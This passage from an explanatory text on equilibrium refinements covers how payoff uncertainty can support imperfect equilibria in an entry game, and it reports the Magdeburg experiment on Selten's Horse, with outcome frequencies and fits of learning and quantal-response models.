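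The entrant can then enter when those payoffs apply and stay out otherwise. An incumbent that sees entry infers that fighting is its better choice, so it fights. Each firm's choice is strictly better than the alternative for every positive $\varepsilon$. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that doubts of this general kind can support every pure Nash equilibrium of every finite game tree with perfect recall.

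The example is odd because the entrant knows more about the incumbent's payoffs than the incumbent does. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore also consider uncertainty about payoffs in which each player knows their own and learns nothing from them about anyone else's. This restriction eliminates (Out, Fight) in the original entry game, because an incumbent that knows it gains from yielding will yield.

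(Out, Fight) can remain an equilibrium once the entrant can also blunder. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the entrant is an unusual type that prefers to go in and blunder. The ordinary entrant stays out, so an incumbent that sees the entrant go in concludes that it faces the unusual type, and fighting is the better reply. This holds even if the incumbent has no doubts about its own payoffs. Properness requires the incumbent to expect Enter rather than Blunder, but only an ordinary entrant would prefer Enter.

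In general, independent doubts about payoffs can support any pure equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the strict best reply to some trembles over whole plans. They can also support some imperfect equilibria. In Nash's "example of instability", for instance, a tiny bonus for each player when both choose their second strategy makes the weakly dominated equilibrium strict. If the players' payoffs may be related, for example because the players had the same game theory teacher, the supporting trembles may also be correlated across players.

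These results do not make every equilibrium equally plausible, because different equilibria require different doubts. Someone who knows the industry may be able to rule out an entrant that wants to blunder, and can then reject the price war. The written payoffs alone would not justify rejecting it.

### People playing Selten's Horse

Neugebauer and colleagues tested perfect equilibrium by having 378 people play Selten's Horse at the University of Magdeburg. In the game's perfect equilibria, players 1 and 2 choose R and everyone gets 1. In its imperfect equilibria, player 1 chooses L and player 3 chooses R, and the three players get 3, 2 and 2 respectively.

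Each person kept the same role throughout. In every period they chose how many of 100 automated plays would use R, which let the experimenters observe mixed strategies directly. "Strangers" met randomly changing opponents from a group of nine, while "partners" stayed in the same group of three. Short sessions had 50 periods. Long sessions lasted two hours, so the number of periods depended on how quickly people played.

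| Treatment | People | Periods | Imperfect outcome | Perfect outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strangers, short** | 162 | 50 | 0.368 | 0.169 |
| **Strangers, long** | 162 | 111–230 | 0.409 | 0.156 |
| **Partners, long** | 54 | 111–230 | 0.734 | 0.099 |

The last two columns show how often play ended with each equilibrium's payoffs, not how often people played the equilibrium. The imperfect outcome occurs whenever player 1 chooses L and player 3 chooses R, whatever player 2 plans. In every treatment, more than half of player 2's choices gave R a probability below 1/3, the lowest value in any imperfect equilibrium. The three players' strategies together formed an equilibrium of either kind in only 3% to 4% of cases among strangers and 20% among partners.

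Player 2's behaviour partly supports Selten. He argued that player 2 should choose L when expecting player 3 to choose R, and L was player 2's most common choice. If player 1 had responded by always choosing R, player 1 would have earned 4, but player 3 would have earned nothing and had reason to switch to L. In the long sessions with strangers, player 1 tended to choose L and R about equally often. If player 2 then chooses L and player 3 chooses R, the three players earn 3.5, 3 and 1 on average. Nobody does worse than in the perfect equilibrium, and players 2 and 3 are playing best replies. Player 1 could gain by choosing R more often, but only until player 3 reacted.

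Neugebauer and colleagues compared the data with several models of learning. In *learning direction theory*, people adjust towards whatever would have been best in the previous period. Most people moved in that direction more often than in the opposite one, except those playing as player 3 among partners. *Impulse response*, a simulation based on this theory, moves each strategy one percentage point per period towards what would have been best in the previous period. Starting from an even mixture, it reaches a perfect equilibrium after about 165 periods.

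The longer sessions did not reach the perfect equilibrium, although the researchers had expected them to because the simulation fitted most of the short sessions well. Among strangers in the long sessions, the frequency of the perfect outcome fell from 0.189 in the first 50 periods to 0.152 in the last 50, but the fall was only weakly significant. *Reinforcement learning*, in which people repeat choices that have earned more in the past, need not lead to an equilibrium at all. It fitted behaviour better than impulse response in 15 of the 18 groups of partners, but in only 7 of the 18 groups in the short sessions.

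*Quantal response* is the model closest to Myerson's idea, because it makes costlier mistakes less likely. If R earns a player $d$ more than L on average, the player chooses R with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda d}}.$$

When $\lambda=0$, the player chooses each option with equal probability, and mistakes become rarer as $\lambda$ grows. In the Horse, the model's main path from random play reaches the perfect equilibria only once $\lambda$ is about 18. The estimates of $\lambda$ were 0.31 for the short sessions, 1.00 for strangers in long sessions and 1.22 for partners. With $\lambda=1$, a player chooses an option that is worse by one point 27% of the time, which is far from the vanishing trembles in Selten's definition.

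But some of this apparent noise may be deliberate. A player 1 who mixes evenly to keep player 3 cooperating looks the same as one who chooses at random. The same problem affects *level-k* models, in which the least sophisticated players choose randomly and each higher level responds to the one below. The best-fitting mixtures put at least 60% of people at the lowest level, but Neugebauer and colleagues think player 1's even mixing probably takes a lot of reasoning.

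The experiment is evidence against perfect equilibrium as a prediction of how people play this game. It is weaker evidence on whether perfect equilibrium correctly describes rational play, because Selten's argument assumes that everyone maximises their own payoff in a single game and expects the others to do the same. Partners were playing a long repeated game, in which player 1 could sensibly give up a point now to keep the others cooperating. Even strangers met the same few people again. The imperfect equilibrium also gives everyone a higher payoff, so people had a reason to aim for its outcome regardless of how they regarded mistakes.

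The Horse also cannot test Myerson's ranking of a player's own mistakes, because each player has only one possible mistake. A direct test would need a game like the entry game with Blunder.
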